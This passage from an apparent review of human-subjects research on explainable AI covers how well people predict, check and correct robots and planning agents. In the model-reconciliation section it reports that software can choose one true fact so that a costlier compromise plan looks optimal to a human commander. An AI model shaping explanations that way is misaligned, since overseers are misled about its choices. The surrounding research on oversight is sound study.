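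The data are too thin to support Zhang and colleagues' further conclusion that people could not detect false statements in the explanations. The estimated odds of marking an explanation as false were 1.6 times higher when it contained a falsehood, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.25 to 10. The researchers found a clearer limitation when they had the language model GPT-4 predict the next move from its own explanations. For the agent that cleared rubble as it went, GPT-4 was right at least 80 percent of the time in most types of situation, but only 40 percent of the time when the agent was about to complete its current goal. The branch covers the rules behind the current move, which are little help in predicting what comes after it.

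### Watching a robot open medicine bottles

People who work beside a robot often have to predict it from memory, without seeing an explanation. Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, tested this with a robot that opened medicine bottles. The robot had learned from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove that measured force. Force matters because some safety caps must be pushed down before they turn, and the push is hard to see on video.

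The researchers divided 150 students into five groups of 30. Everyone watched one video of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing. One group saw only the videos. Another also saw a live chart of the robot's action steps, such as "grasp", "push" and "twist". A third saw live force readings, shown as colors on a picture of the gripper, and a fourth saw both displays. After each video, the last group read a short text about why the robot had succeeded or failed. The researchers wrote this text themselves. In one example, they wrote that the key actions were pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times.

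Everyone then rated how much they trusted the robot to open a bottle. Finally, they watched a new, successful attempt without any explanation and chose the next action from eight options after each step. *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) gives the averages.

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Trust, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 71.7 |
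| Force readings | 54% | 75.7 |
| Text summary | 59% | 70.1 |
| Action steps | 64% | 81.9 |
| Action steps and force readings | 64% | 82.6 |

The action steps, with or without force readings, improved predictions and raised trust. The text summary improved predictions (p = .036) but did not raise trust, and force readings alone did not significantly improve either. Five groups allow ten comparisons on each measure, and after a standard correction for this, only the two prediction gains from the action steps remain significant. Higher trust was not necessarily an improvement, since all the groups had watched the same robot succeed once and fail once.

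Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust, reasoning that people trust a machine more when they can predict it. The text group doesn't fit this view, because its members predicted better than people without an explanation but their trust was, if anything, slightly lower.

The table gives some support for the idea that people trust a robot more with a detailed live display than with a short summary. For predictions, the action steps beat the text by only 5 percentage points, and the data are compatible with anything from a 16-point advantage for the steps to a 7-point advantage for the text. The two explanations also differed in format (a chart or a sentence), amount of detail and timing, because people saw the chart during the video and the text afterwards. The researchers point out the differences in detail and timing.

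Adding force readings to the action steps is a better test of whether more content helps people predict, because both groups saw the steps live in the same format. Average prediction accuracy was 64.1 percent without the readings and 64.4 percent with them, although the data are consistent with an effect of up to about 11 points in either direction. The robot opened bottles more reliably when it used the force readings together with its action plan. The readings were less useful to people predicting its next action, because a red patch on the gripper shows that it is pressing hard but not whether it will twist or let go.

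### Watching a plan fail in simulation

In *PerceptTwin*, Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026) asked 93 people to predict whether a robot's entire plan would succeed. Their software converts the robot's map of its surroundings into a simulation in which the plan can run before the robot tries it. For the baseline, participants watched a video that showed the static scene from several angles as a point cloud, the dots that a robot's sensors record for surfaces. For the comparison, they watched the plan run in the simulation. In both cases, they also had a picture of the scene.

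Two of the five questions concerned logic. In these, the robot could carry out every action but might stack a tower of blocks in the wrong order. The other three concerned consistency, and each involved an impossible action, such as a one-armed robot opening a fridge while holding a mug. The simulation could display an error message for these actions. Accuracy rose for both types of question, but the increase was significant only for consistency, where it was as much as 18 percent.

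The consistency questions leave almost nothing to predict, because the error message tells viewers that an action has failed and they only need to believe it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a test of next-action prediction rules out explanations that include the next action, even when users would want that information. The same problem arises when an explanation includes a plan's outcome. The logic questions required more of people, who had to compare the finished tower with the instructions, but that is inspecting a result rather than predicting it. There were only two logic questions, so the lack of a significant gain is weak evidence that the simulation doesn't help.

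All three consistency plans were faulty, so anyone who answered "fail" more often would also have scored better. Including workable plans with similar actions would show whether the simulation also caused false alarms.

The result still has practical value because the simulation includes a constraint that people overlook. Most people could hold a mug and open a fridge at the same time, and Gauthier and colleagues suspect that participants judged the robot by what a person could do, even though they knew it had one arm. The simulation accounts for this only because its designers wrote down the rule that the robot needs a free hand. Similarly, a simulation of the depot would stop the truck at the bridge only if someone had included the weight limit.

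The experiment changed the format, content and amount of information at once. To separate their effects, researchers could add the error message as text to the static scene, and show other participants the simulated run without messages. If the text alone produced the gain, a designer could omit the simulated video, though software would still have to check the plan.

### Following advice instead of predicting it

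Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven types of explanation with no explanation in a study of human-agent teamwork. They measured whether people followed an agent's advice but did not measure whether people could predict it. In the main task, 286 Mechanical Turk workers answered 14 multiple-choice questions about imaginary people. An agent suggested an answer to each question and was wrong five times. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and the explanations for wrong suggestions supported those suggestions.

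The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people accepted good or bad advice, how many questions they got right, how long they took or how much they trusted the agent. Each condition had only about 36 people, so the study could have missed moderate effects. Most of the explanations differed in both format and content. A decision tree with three true/false checks, for instance, gives different information from three similar past cases or a list of probabilities.

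The study has little bearing on forward prediction because the instructions said that a different agent gave each suggestion, so people had no single policy to learn. The final questionnaire asked whether they could repeat the agent's steps, but the study did not require them to do so.

### Typical behavior and rare faults

A high prediction score can conceal complete ignorance of a rare fault. If a controller misbehaves in a share $r$ of situations, a person's overall accuracy is

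$$A = (1-r)\,A_{\text{usual}} + r\,A_{\text{fault}}.$$

Suppose that $r$ is 2 percent. Someone who predicts the usual behavior perfectly but knows nothing about the fault will still be right 98 percent of the time. A short test will probably not include the fault. The chance that it appears at least once is $1 - 0.98^4$, or about 8 percent, in four randomly chosen situations, and about 25 percent in 14. Experimenters usually choose situations deliberately, but if they choose typical ones, the chance is even lower.

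Good predictions do help people notice one kind of fault, a departure from what the machine normally does. One action sequence in the bottle study repeats a cycle of grasping, pushing, twisting, letting go and moving back. A person who knows that cycle will probably notice if the robot skips a push. But if the fault is in the policy or plan itself, as at the depot, a person who predicts the machine well will expect the wrong action.

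People may also correct a model better if they make their own estimate before seeing it. In one of the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated each price before they saw the model. Those who saw the formula then corrected its errors on unusual apartments better than similar groups had in the earlier experiments. The researchers suggest that people were more likely to notice an odd apartment when they looked at it before the formula took up their attention. A supervisor might similarly benefit from sketching a route before reading the planner's.

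The best format may change with the task. Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, had 17 people direct a simulated car through a city with navigation advice that was wrong 30 percent of the time. The researchers told them that an irrelevant reason, such as the time of day, was a sign of bad advice. People followed bad advice less often when it was explained in ordinary language than when it was explained with a saliency map (p < .01). The researchers report no significant difference between language and decision trees. Language had an advantage here because a sentence such as "turn left because it's near noon" states the warning sign outright, but people seldom learn the signs of real faults in advance.

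Researchers can learn more about faults from prediction tests by choosing situations in which a wrong action would be serious. They can also ask people what would have to change for the agent to act differently, as Gyevnar and Towers propose. If a supervisor wrongly says that a heavier truck would take another route, the answer reveals a false belief about the planner that a question about the next stop would miss. People given a complete decision tree could also look for dangerous branches that no clip had shown, such as one that keeps the car at full speed when traffic ahead has stopped. Participants in the driving experiment had a complete tree but were asked only about the four clips.

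## Finding errors in plans and in the agents that make them

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to decide whether a complete set of rules for a robot team could ever lead to failure.

### Judging a complete set of rules

The robots were the blue team in a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, the team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. The rules limited where the robots could be at certain times. A set of rules was valid only if every route that obeyed it led to a blue win.

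The rules were in signal temporal logic (the "STL" of the title), a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. In this language, $G$ ("globally") means that a condition holds at every moment in an interval, and $F$ ("finally") means that it holds at some moment in the interval. An invented rule might be:

$$G_{[0,30]}(\text{distance to red} > 1)\;\wedge\;F_{[0,20]}(\text{at the flag}).$$

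The rule requires the robot to stay more than one square away from every red player from step 0 to step 30 and to reach the flag by step 20. It is invalid, though it sounds safe, because a robot that walks to the flag and stops there obeys the rule but never brings the flag home. The rule is complete because it determines whether the robot may take any given route, but the reader still has to think of the route that obeys it and loses.

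Some rules appeared as formulas, some as indented English with one condition per line, and some as decision trees. Each person judged 30 cases and chose one of three answers: the rules are valid, they are invalid because no route can obey them, or they are invalid because some permitted route loses. Random guessing would be correct 33 percent of the time. Half of the cases were valid, so answering "valid" every time would be correct about 50 percent of the time.

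People averaged 45 percent, which is better than random guessing but worse than they would have scored by approving everything without reading it. The scoring was somewhat harsh, since a person who saw that a rule was invalid but chose the wrong reason apparently got no credit. Even so, the result is poor given that people could see every rule.

The format made no significant difference, although people tended to prefer the English version. The decision tree did help in the driving experiment, but people there had to follow only one branch for each clip. Here they had to consider every route the rules allowed, and putting the symbols into words does not shorten that search. The complexity of the rules had no significant effect either, though people tended to make slightly more errors on the more complex ones.

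Most answers about valid rules were right, but most answers about rules that allowed a loss were wrong. This difference reveals a bias, because random guessing would be equally accurate on both kinds of rule. The errors on losing rules would not be enough to show it, since someone guessing among the three possible answers would also get most of those rules wrong. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it. For example, a reader of the invented rule who pictures a robot fetching the flag and going straight home would approve the rule.

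The team found a similar weakness when they reanalyzed data from Greenman and colleagues, whose participants had studied or worked with a related logic. Those participants judged whether a single recorded sequence of events obeyed a rule, a much smaller task than considering all possible routes. They did better overall but had the most trouble with sequences that broke the rule.

Thirteen of the 62 people in the capture-the-flag experiment were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Greater familiarity was weakly correlated with higher scores (0.28). The 13 were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong, though the group is too small to rule out a modest difference. The other 49 were only slightly more confident when they were right, so a supervisor could hardly use either group's confidence to decide which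 approvals to recheck.

Researchers who design such rules often say they are easy for people to interpret. Siu and colleagues searched one database for papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that made this claim about temporal logic. Three cited social science research to support it, and none had tested the claim on people other than their own authors.

### Too trusting, or unable to tell

A reviewer who approves too many faulty rules may be able to recognize faults but reject a rule only when certain. Or the reviewer may be unable to tell good rules from bad ones. Psychologists separate these problems with two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of invalid rules that a person rejects, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of valid rules that the person rejects. Sensitivity, written $d'$ ("d-prime"), is

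$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A share of 50 percent becomes 0, 69 percent about 0.5, 31 percent about −0.5 and 7 percent about −1.5. A person who rejects valid and invalid rules equally often has a $d'$ of 0.

Suppose that three reviewers each check 100 invalid and 100 valid rules.

| Reviewer | Invalid rules rejected | Valid rules rejected | Accuracy | $d'$ |
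|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 31 | 7 | 62% | 1.0 |
| Ben | 31 | 31 | 50% | 0 |
| Carla | 69 | 31 | 69% | 1.0 |

Ana and Ben both miss 69 invalid rules. But Ana rejects very few valid ones, so when she rejects a rule, it is probably invalid. Ben is as likely to reject a valid rule as an invalid one. If someone told Ana that half the rules were invalid, or fined her for each one she missed, she might become more suspicious and perform like Carla, who is as good as Ana at telling valid rules from invalid ones. The same treatment would only make Ben reject more rules of both kinds, so he needs training or a better explanation.

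Siu and colleagues did not calculate $d'$, and their participants probably had both problems to some degree. The payment scheme may have added to the bias. People earned the same for approving a valid rule as for catching an invalid one, whereas in real life approving a dangerous rule usually does far more harm than rejecting a valid one.

### Making people show their work

In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people explore the rules before judging them. In this simpler game, a blue robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each person judged ten cases as valid or invalid, so random guessing would average 50 percent correct.

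A control group only judged whether the rules were valid. The other two groups also had to draw routes, a form of active learning. They had to support an answer of "valid" with three routes that obeyed the rules and won, or an answer of "invalid" with one that obeyed the rules and lost. For one of these groups, software rejected any route that broke the rules.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
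|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 percent. The groups did not differ significantly, but with about 15 people in each, the experiment could not detect small effects. The published averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a 16-point gain to a 6-point loss for the group with feedback relative to the control group. The team also excluded eight people who seemed to have given up, including four from the control group and one from the group with feedback. These exclusions may have hidden part of a real benefit from feedback.

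The rise from 45 percent in the original study to 65 percent in the follow-up looks large, but most of it could come from having fewer answers to choose from. If people either know an answer or guess evenly, the share $k$ that they know is

$$k = \frac{A - g}{1 - g},$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $g$ is the accuracy of random guessing. This gives about 18 percent for the original study and 30 percent for the follow-up. Someone who knew 18 percent of the answers would score 45 percent with three options and 59 percent with two. The formula is only a rough guide, because people do not guess evenly if they are biased. The studies also differed in other ways. The follow-up used longer rules, which should have made it harder, but it paid more per correct answer and left out the people who gave up.

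Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid rules, so the bias toward "valid" did not clearly reappear. Performance was still weak. An unbiased reviewer with 65 percent accuracy has a $d'$ of about 0.8 and misses roughly a third of the invalid rules. Removing the bias would therefore not be enough to make people reliable checkers.

The routes that people drew help explain why. When the rules were invalid, people who drew routes that obeyed them were more likely to give the wrong answer. Many had presumably drawn three permitted routes that won and concluded that the rules were valid, even though another permitted route could still lose. Some of those who answered correctly had drawn a losing route that the rules forbade, which did not show that the rules were invalid. In the group without feedback, 34 percent of all routes broke the rules.

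One participant had a better method, which was to look for a losing route rather than a winning one. This person imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it could not get caught, the participant then checked whether it could reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for losing routes, or having software generate borderline routes for people to inspect. The software would not need to know everything that people want from the robot, because they could judge each route themselves.

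### Supplying the missing facts

If software knows what a person already believes, it can also pick out the facts that person needs to judge a plan. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested this at Arizona State University with a mock search-and-rescue task, described in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. A commander outside a damaged building has a map from before the disaster, while the robot inside has an up-to-date one. A sensible plan can therefore look needlessly long or impossible to the commander. The robot's software explains the plan by listing changes to the old map, a process the researchers call model reconciliation.

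Let $M$ be the commander's map, $E$ the listed changes, and $C(\pi, M+E)$ the cost of plan $\pi$ on the updated map. The explanation is complete if

$$C(\pi, M+E) = \min_{\pi'} C(\pi', M+E),$$

which means that no other plan is cheaper once the commander has updated the map.

Suppose the old map shows a short west corridor that is open and a longer east corridor that is blocked. Since then, the west corridor has collapsed, a crew has cleared the east one, and the ceiling of a distant storeroom has fallen in. The robot takes the east corridor. A full explanation lists all three changes. A minimal complete explanation leaves out the storeroom. A "plan patch" includes only changes that affect the robot's steps, so it mentions only that the east corridor is open. With the patch, the commander can see that the plan will work, but the west corridor still looks like a shorter route.

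The researchers showed 27 people 12 maps each and asked them to judge whether the robot's plan was optimal or merely workable. Participants gained 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could skip a map without penalty or give up 5 points to see an explanation. When the robot had chosen its own best plan, the explanation was one of these three types, picked at random.

Those who asked for an explanation were right in the large majority of cases. This was also true on the few maps where the plan patch did not rule out a better route and the expected answer was "workable". People were therefore using the new facts to compare routes, rather than giving the top rating to every plan that came with an explanation.

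This task was much easier than checking temporal-logic rules because the commander had to judge only one route on a map, rather than every route that a formula permits. The software had also done the hardest part by finding the facts that settled the question. A person who learns that the west corridor has collapsed can immediately see why the robot avoided it, but someone reading a complete set of rules has to find the decisive case alone.

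People did well with both selected and full explanations, so the results do not show that selected ones work better. The maps contained few changes, so even the full list was short. In a related study, participants explained plans to a teammate who had an outdated map. The 12 who could write as much as they liked mostly listed every change, while most of the explanations from the 10 who had to be brief were minimal and complete. A fairer test of selection would compare temporal-logic rules alone with the same rules plus one well-chosen example route.

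### Could the explanations have misled anyone?

The researchers warned people that they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible plan, but never showed them one. The robot's map and the facts it supplied were always correct. The high success rate therefore shows that people can recognize a good plan when they learn the right facts, but not that they would have rejected a bad plan with a plausible explanation. Without such plans, nobody can calculate $d'$ for dangerous mistakes.

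The scoring also measured whether people drew the right conclusion from the facts they had, even if that conclusion was false. When a plan patch left a better route apparently open, the researchers counted "workable" as the correct decision, although the robot's plan was optimal on the current map. People who reasoned carefully from the selective explanation therefore underrated a good plan. This mistake was harmless, but a selective explanation can also make a plan look better than it is.

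The experiment included plans that could have had this effect. For some maps, the robot could choose a plan closer to what the person expected, so that it had less to explain. An earlier version of the paper, by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), gives the average costs.

| Type of plan | Average number of facts explained | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
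| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Plan that fits the old map | 0 | 16 |

These averages come from different numbers of cases, so the gaps between them may partly reflect which maps they cover. But the mechanism is clear. The software chose the single fact so that the compromise plan would look like the best one on the updated map, although a better route was available to the robot. A person could therefore reason correctly from a true explanation and still wrongly conclude that the plan was the best one. The researchers did not separately report how people judged these plans.

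People also have to realize that they need an explanation. When the plan looked worse than another route on the old map, people did not ask for an explanation about 40 percent of the time. Some may have spotted the problem and answered "workable" to save 5 points, but Chakraborti and colleagues think it more likely that people did not work out that the other route looked better. Either way, the success rates for explanations include only people who asked, who may have been more careful.

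A robot's explanations could be dangerous if its own map were wrong. If the map wrongly showed the east corridor as clear, the robot would give that as a reason for its plan. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) gives some idea of the harm that wrong assistance can do. Testers looked for defects in video games, with or without help from a model that interprets images and text. On cases that the model had misjudged, testers with its help were right 20.3 percent of the time, and those working alone 32.2 percent. Giving the assisted testers relevant background knowledge as well raised their figure to 27.4 percent. The model judged images rather than making plans, but a commander with a mistaken robot would also have to recognize that its help was wrong.

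### A procedure for locating faults

The Oregon State group came to suspect that people also need help using an explanation. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) traces this idea to the group's studies of strategy games. People were spending effort on inventing a way to study the agent as well as on understanding it. In the tank game, for instance, only eight people described the agent's "paranoia".

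The group adapted the after-action review, a debriefing method that the U.S. Army devised in the 1970s. For each decision, the reviewer says what should happen, watches what happens, explains why, and says what the agent should change. The method is meant to make people commit to an expectation and then examine the agent's reasons in a fixed order.

They tried it on an agent that played a simplified version of StarCraft II, in which two computer players send troops down two lanes toward each other's bases. The agent considers its possible purchases and the opponent's possible replies, predicts the resulting situations, and repeats this for one more round. In simplified form, it values a situation $s$ by

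$$V(s) = \max_a \min_b V\bigl(T(s,a,b)\bigr).$$

Here $a$ is the agent's purchase, $b$ is the opponent's, and $T$ is the agent's prediction of the next situation. The agent assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the agent, and it picks the purchase with the best outcome under that assumption. At the end of the look-ahead, a neural network estimates the agent's chance of winning. Both $T$ and the final estimates come from training, so either can be wrong. The explanation is a tree diagram of the predicted purchases, situations and outcomes.

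In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), 22 students used the procedure with either a deep or a shallow version of this tree. The shallow tree showed only the possible purchases and their estimated values, while the deep one also showed the situations the agent expected to follow. Both came from the same agent, so the study compared the two levels of detail directly. The 11 students with the deep tree made nine reports of faults or confusing points based on the explanation, and the 11 with the shallow tree made four.

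The numbers are small, but the groups reported different kinds of problems. All four reports from the shallow group were objections to the agent's strategy, such as not spending all its money. Students with the deep tree could also use its extra detail to check individual predictions against the game. One noticed that the agent had expected the wrong number of troops. The study had no list of known faults, so the number each group missed is unknown.

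In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) then tested the after-action review itself. They recruited 65 people who had played strategy games but had never taken a class in AI, and gave them all the same explanations. About half followed the review. They answered questions about why the agent had acted as it did and what they would change, worked through the tree one row at a time, and could label each problem they found. The others only had to say what the agent had done and could then search the tree in any order.

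The explanations contained ten known faults across two of the agent's decisions. Some were impossible predictions. In one, the agent predicted two units of a certain type for the next round, although it had seen only one building that could produce them, and each building makes one unit per round. Others were inconsistent forecasts, such as a chance of winning of over 99 percent for one purchase and 0.1 percent for a very similar one.

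| | With after-action review | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the known faults found (recall) | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified a known fault (precision) | 18% | 12% |

Recall includes partial credit, because people earned points separately for marking a fault's location and for describing it. The difference of 15 percentage points is well established (p < .0001), and the data are compatible with a true difference of about 9 to 22 points. The difference in precision is less certain (p = .046). On average, people who used the review found about three times the share of faults that people without it found. Khanna and colleagues write that people who used it were almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities.

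People who report more problems will find more faults even if they choose at random. $d'$ is meant to correct for this, but it requires a false-alarm rate, and the experiment had no set of faultless items from which to calculate one. Still, the precision figures suggest that the procedure did more than increase the number of reports. On average, the review group made about seven more reports than the other group and was credited with about one and a half more faults. That is roughly one fault for every four or five extra reports, a higher rate than the other group achieved across all its reports.

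Low precision does not mean that the remaining reports were all mistaken, because the researchers had told people to report anything that seemed a problem, and several reports could describe the same fault. Some of the successful reports identified numerical inconsistencies. One person pointed out that the numbers of marines added up to nine while the game area showed only six.

It is unclear which part of the procedure helped. The review group spent significantly more time on both decisions, and their instructions had them examine each row before moving on. Either might account for much of the gain. In the temporal-logic follow-up, people who drew routes took about twice as long as the control group without a significant improvement, so extra time alone was not enough there. But those faults were in routes that people had to imagine, whereas every fault in the game was somewhere on the screen,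 so a more systematic search was likely to help.

The conditions also made faults easier to find. The researchers cut the tree down to a part that contained all the faults, and exaggerated some that people in a pilot study had rarely noticed. They told participants in advance that the agent would lose and that their task was to find problems. Reviewers who expect a plan to be sound might search less thoroughly, and the experiment does not show whether the procedure would correct for this. Even so, people who used the procedure missed more than three-quarters of the faults.

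Participants also spent 10 to 40 minutes on each decision. At that rate, reviewing a full game of 40 decisions would take roughly 7 to 27 hours, so someone would have to choose which decisions to examine. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a tool that leaves this choice to the reviewer, who watches a recording and asks a language model about anything that looks odd. In its example, an agent keeps chopping wood after its human partner has enough to build a house, and the partner asks which phase of its policy the agent was in. This could save a great deal of reading, but only when a fault has produced behavior that the reviewer notices. An impossible prediction that happened to lead to a sensible move would probably go unexamined.

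## Correcting plans and helping robots recover

To correct a fault they have noticed, a person needs to know which step fails, why it fails, and what they can do about it. They can predict a machine's next move without knowing any of this. A statement of confidence, such as "60 percent sure", may help them decide whether to accept a plan, but it does not help them diagnose a fault. Suppose a robot stops at a table because it cannot find a cup. The person needs to know whether to move a cereal box that is in front of the cup or fetch the cup from another room.

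### Four ways to explain a failed action

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested what people without technical training need to know in such cases. Their simulated robot had to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It failed for one of six reasons. For example, the object could be missing, out of sight, too far away or too close to other objects. The researchers wrote four types of explanation, which differed in whether they included context (the reason for the failure) and history (the last action that had succeeded). In shortened form, the explanations for an object that was out of sight were:

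| Type | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Action | The robot could not find the object. |
| Action and context | The robot could not find the object because something is in front of it. |
| Action and history | The robot finished scanning the area but could not find the object. |
| Action, context and history | The robot finished scanning the area but could not find the object because something is in front of it. |

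The analysis covered 70 online workers. Each watched six failures without an explanation, then 12 more with one of the four types of explanation or with none. After each failure, they identified the cause and the remedy but did not carry out the repair. The researchers compared how much each group improved between the two stages.

People whose explanations included context improved more at identifying causes than people with no explanation (p = .001) and people whose explanations lacked context (p = .014). This is unsurprising because the context gave them the cause, and they only had to recognize it among the answers. Context also helped people choose a remedy, which takes a further step, compared with no explanation (p = .007). The researchers report no significant advantage over explanations without context on that task, although an earlier version, *Explainable AI for System Failures*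 (2020), did find one.

The evidence for history is weaker. People whose explanations included history improved more than people with no explanation on causes (p = .003) and remedies (p = .006). But half of them also received context, and comparing them with people who had no explanation doesn't show the effect of adding history to an explanation. The version with both history and context had the highest average scores, though the researchers report no significant lead over context alone. History could plausibly help people locate a fault. For example, if the robot has finished scanning the table, its navigation must have worked.

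Das and colleagues also trained software to write the fullest type of explanation. In an office not included in its training, its explanations were correct about 82 percent of the time on average. In a second experiment with 41 people, these explanations clearly helped people identify causes (p < .001), but the evidence that they helped people identify remedies was borderline (p = .06). The software sometimes confused objects that were too far away with objects that were too close to other objects, so a person who believed the wrong explanation would move the object the wrong way.

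### Explaining before or after the failure

An explanation can correctly identify the failed action and still lead people to the wrong cause. In *Reactive or Proactive?* (2024), LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues showed 186 people online three videos each of a robot that had to put a screw in a tray of gearbox parts. The robot failed in every video because the screw bin was empty, someone moved the bin, or the tray was out of reach.

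One version of the robot only announced that it could not complete its task. Another said after the failure which action had gone wrong, for example that it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. A third continuously checked the assumptions behind its plan and, as soon as one proved false, gave that as the reason it would not be able to continue. The table shows how many people then identified the right cause.

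| Actual cause | No reason | Failed action, after the failure | False assumption, before the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Tray out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

When the bin was empty, 52 percent of people told only which action had failed thought the bin contained screws that the robot could not detect, compared with 5 percent of people given no reason. The explanation was true, but it could lead someone to adjust the camera instead of refilling the bin.

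The early warnings also produced the highest trust, at 4.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the later explanations and 3.7 when the robot gave no reason. But only the early warnings stated the underlying cause, so they differed from the later explanations in content as well as timing. The content probably explains most of the better diagnoses, since "the tray is too far away" is equally informative a minute later. To test timing alone, researchers could give the same reason to some people before the failure and to others after it. An early warning might be more valuable for repair, because a coworker could move the tray closer before the robot reached it, though the viewers had no chance to do this.

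### Helping a robot fill a shelf

*Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden in which people had to fix a robot's failures themselves. The analysis covered 55 people who had never worked physically with a robot. The robot moved household objects from a table to a shelf, but sometimes it could not pick up an object, carry it, or place it where it belonged. The person then had to hand the object to the robot, or take it from the robot and put it on the shelf.

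The robot explained each failure aloud at one of three levels of detail. When it could not place an object, at the low level it said "I can't place the object", followed by "Place it for me". At the medium level, it added that the destination was out of its arm's reach. At the high level, it also said that it could still carry the object, and asked the person to put the object on the part of the shelf that the robot could not reach.

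In the first of four rounds, 2 of the 11 people given the low level of detail put the object in the right place, compared with 20 of the 33 given the high level (p = .034). People with less information knew which action had failed and that they had to complete it, but the researchers suspect they used the upper shelf because they did not realize that the object belonged on the lower one.

The level of detail made no difference when the robot failed to pick something up. Anyone could see the problem, and everyone with the low or the high level solved it. When the robot could not carry an object, people with the medium level did worst. Six of 11 succeeded, compared with 9 of 11 at the low level and 32 of 33 at the high level. The researchers suggest that extra information can get in the way if it does not point to a solution. People with the medium level were also slower than those with the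 low level (p = .006), which fits this idea. But everyone with the medium level succeeded by the third round, and with 11 people, their lower success rate could be partly chance.

Two groups started with the high level and received shorter explanations in later rounds, to test whether people could learn a remedy once and then manage with less explanation. In the third round, when both groups heard the low level, 2 of 11 people in one group and 4 of 11 in the other placed the object correctly, compared with 8 of 11 among those who still heard the high level. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues concluded that people with shortened explanations performed comparably, but that is hard to reconcile with the gap between 2 of 11 and 8 of 11, which would arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time. The two groups did better in the last round, with 5 and 7 successes.

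After the first round, people's satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between levels (p = .29), although people given the high level had placed the object correctly more than three times as often as those given the low level.

Two smaller studies from Ben-Gurion University add little to this. In *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI*, Kumar and Edan (2025) tested two dialogues in which people could ask a sorting robot what had gone wrong and why. One dialogue gave a brief reason and the other a fuller one. In an example of the fuller version, the robot asked the person to move a cube inside a marked square. Five of the ten participants fixed the error with the brief version and eight with the fuller one, but the sample is too small to show which was better. In *Exploratory user study on verbalization of explanations*, Kumar, Parmet and Edan (2024)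 used a gear-assembly task, and the only significant difference they found was in trust, between the medium and low levels of explanation.

Some robots can suggest a fix or carry it out themselves. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes software that produces both explanations and recovery suggestions, with 78 to 100 percent accuracy in simulated tests, but its developers have not yet studied whether it helps users. In an online study reported in *REX* (2024), the robot made the repair itself, and people trusted it more and were more satisfied when it gave its reasons. Because participants made no repairs, the study does not show whether explanations help people make them.

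### Steering a stuck robot

At Ben-Gurion University, Kumar, Keidar and Edan (2024), in *Levels of explanation*, gave people the remedy directly, in the form of driving instructions. Sixty students remotely operated a robot that visited three patients in a mock clinic. The robot drove by itself until it reached an obstacle, then stopped and told the student how to steer around it. Half of the students had 70 seconds for each obstacle and the other half had no limit. Every student received a different level of explanation at each of the three obstacles:

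- **High.** Eight separate instructions, such as "Turn left 90 degrees" and then "Move forward". Each came only after the student had completed the previous one.
- **Medium.** Four combined instructions, such as "Turn left and move forward", also one at a time.
- **Low.** One sentence at the start, "Turn left, then turn right and then right again and finally turn left".

Students at the medium level received each instruction when they needed it, but those at the low level had to remember the whole route, so the two levels differed in timing as well as detail. The high and medium levels both gave instructions step by step and differed mainly in wording. However, the high level also divided the route into smaller steps and later reminded students to check the patient's readings. The reminder may have affected completion time, which included treating the patient, but it came too late to affect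 collisions with the obstacle.

The table gives the p-values for both comparisons. Where a difference was significant, the more detailed level was always better.

| Measure | Medium vs. low, time limit | Medium vs. low, no limit | High vs. medium, time limit | High vs. medium, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | < .001 | .002 | 1.0 | .025 |
| Wrong movements | < .001 | < .001 | .11 | .003 |
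| Requests for clarification | < .001 | .001 | .12 | .044 |
| Completion time | .023 | .03 | .98 | .26 |
| Trust | < .001 | < .001 | .20 | .076 |

The low level was worse on every measure, with and without a time limit, and the high level also outperformed it on all of them. The medium level was hardly wordier than the low one, so much of its advantage probably came from timing, although the low level also left out the forward movements. Kumar and colleagues did not test a detailed list delivered all at once, because they expected it to overload people. Testing it would have shown how much detail helps when people have to remember it.

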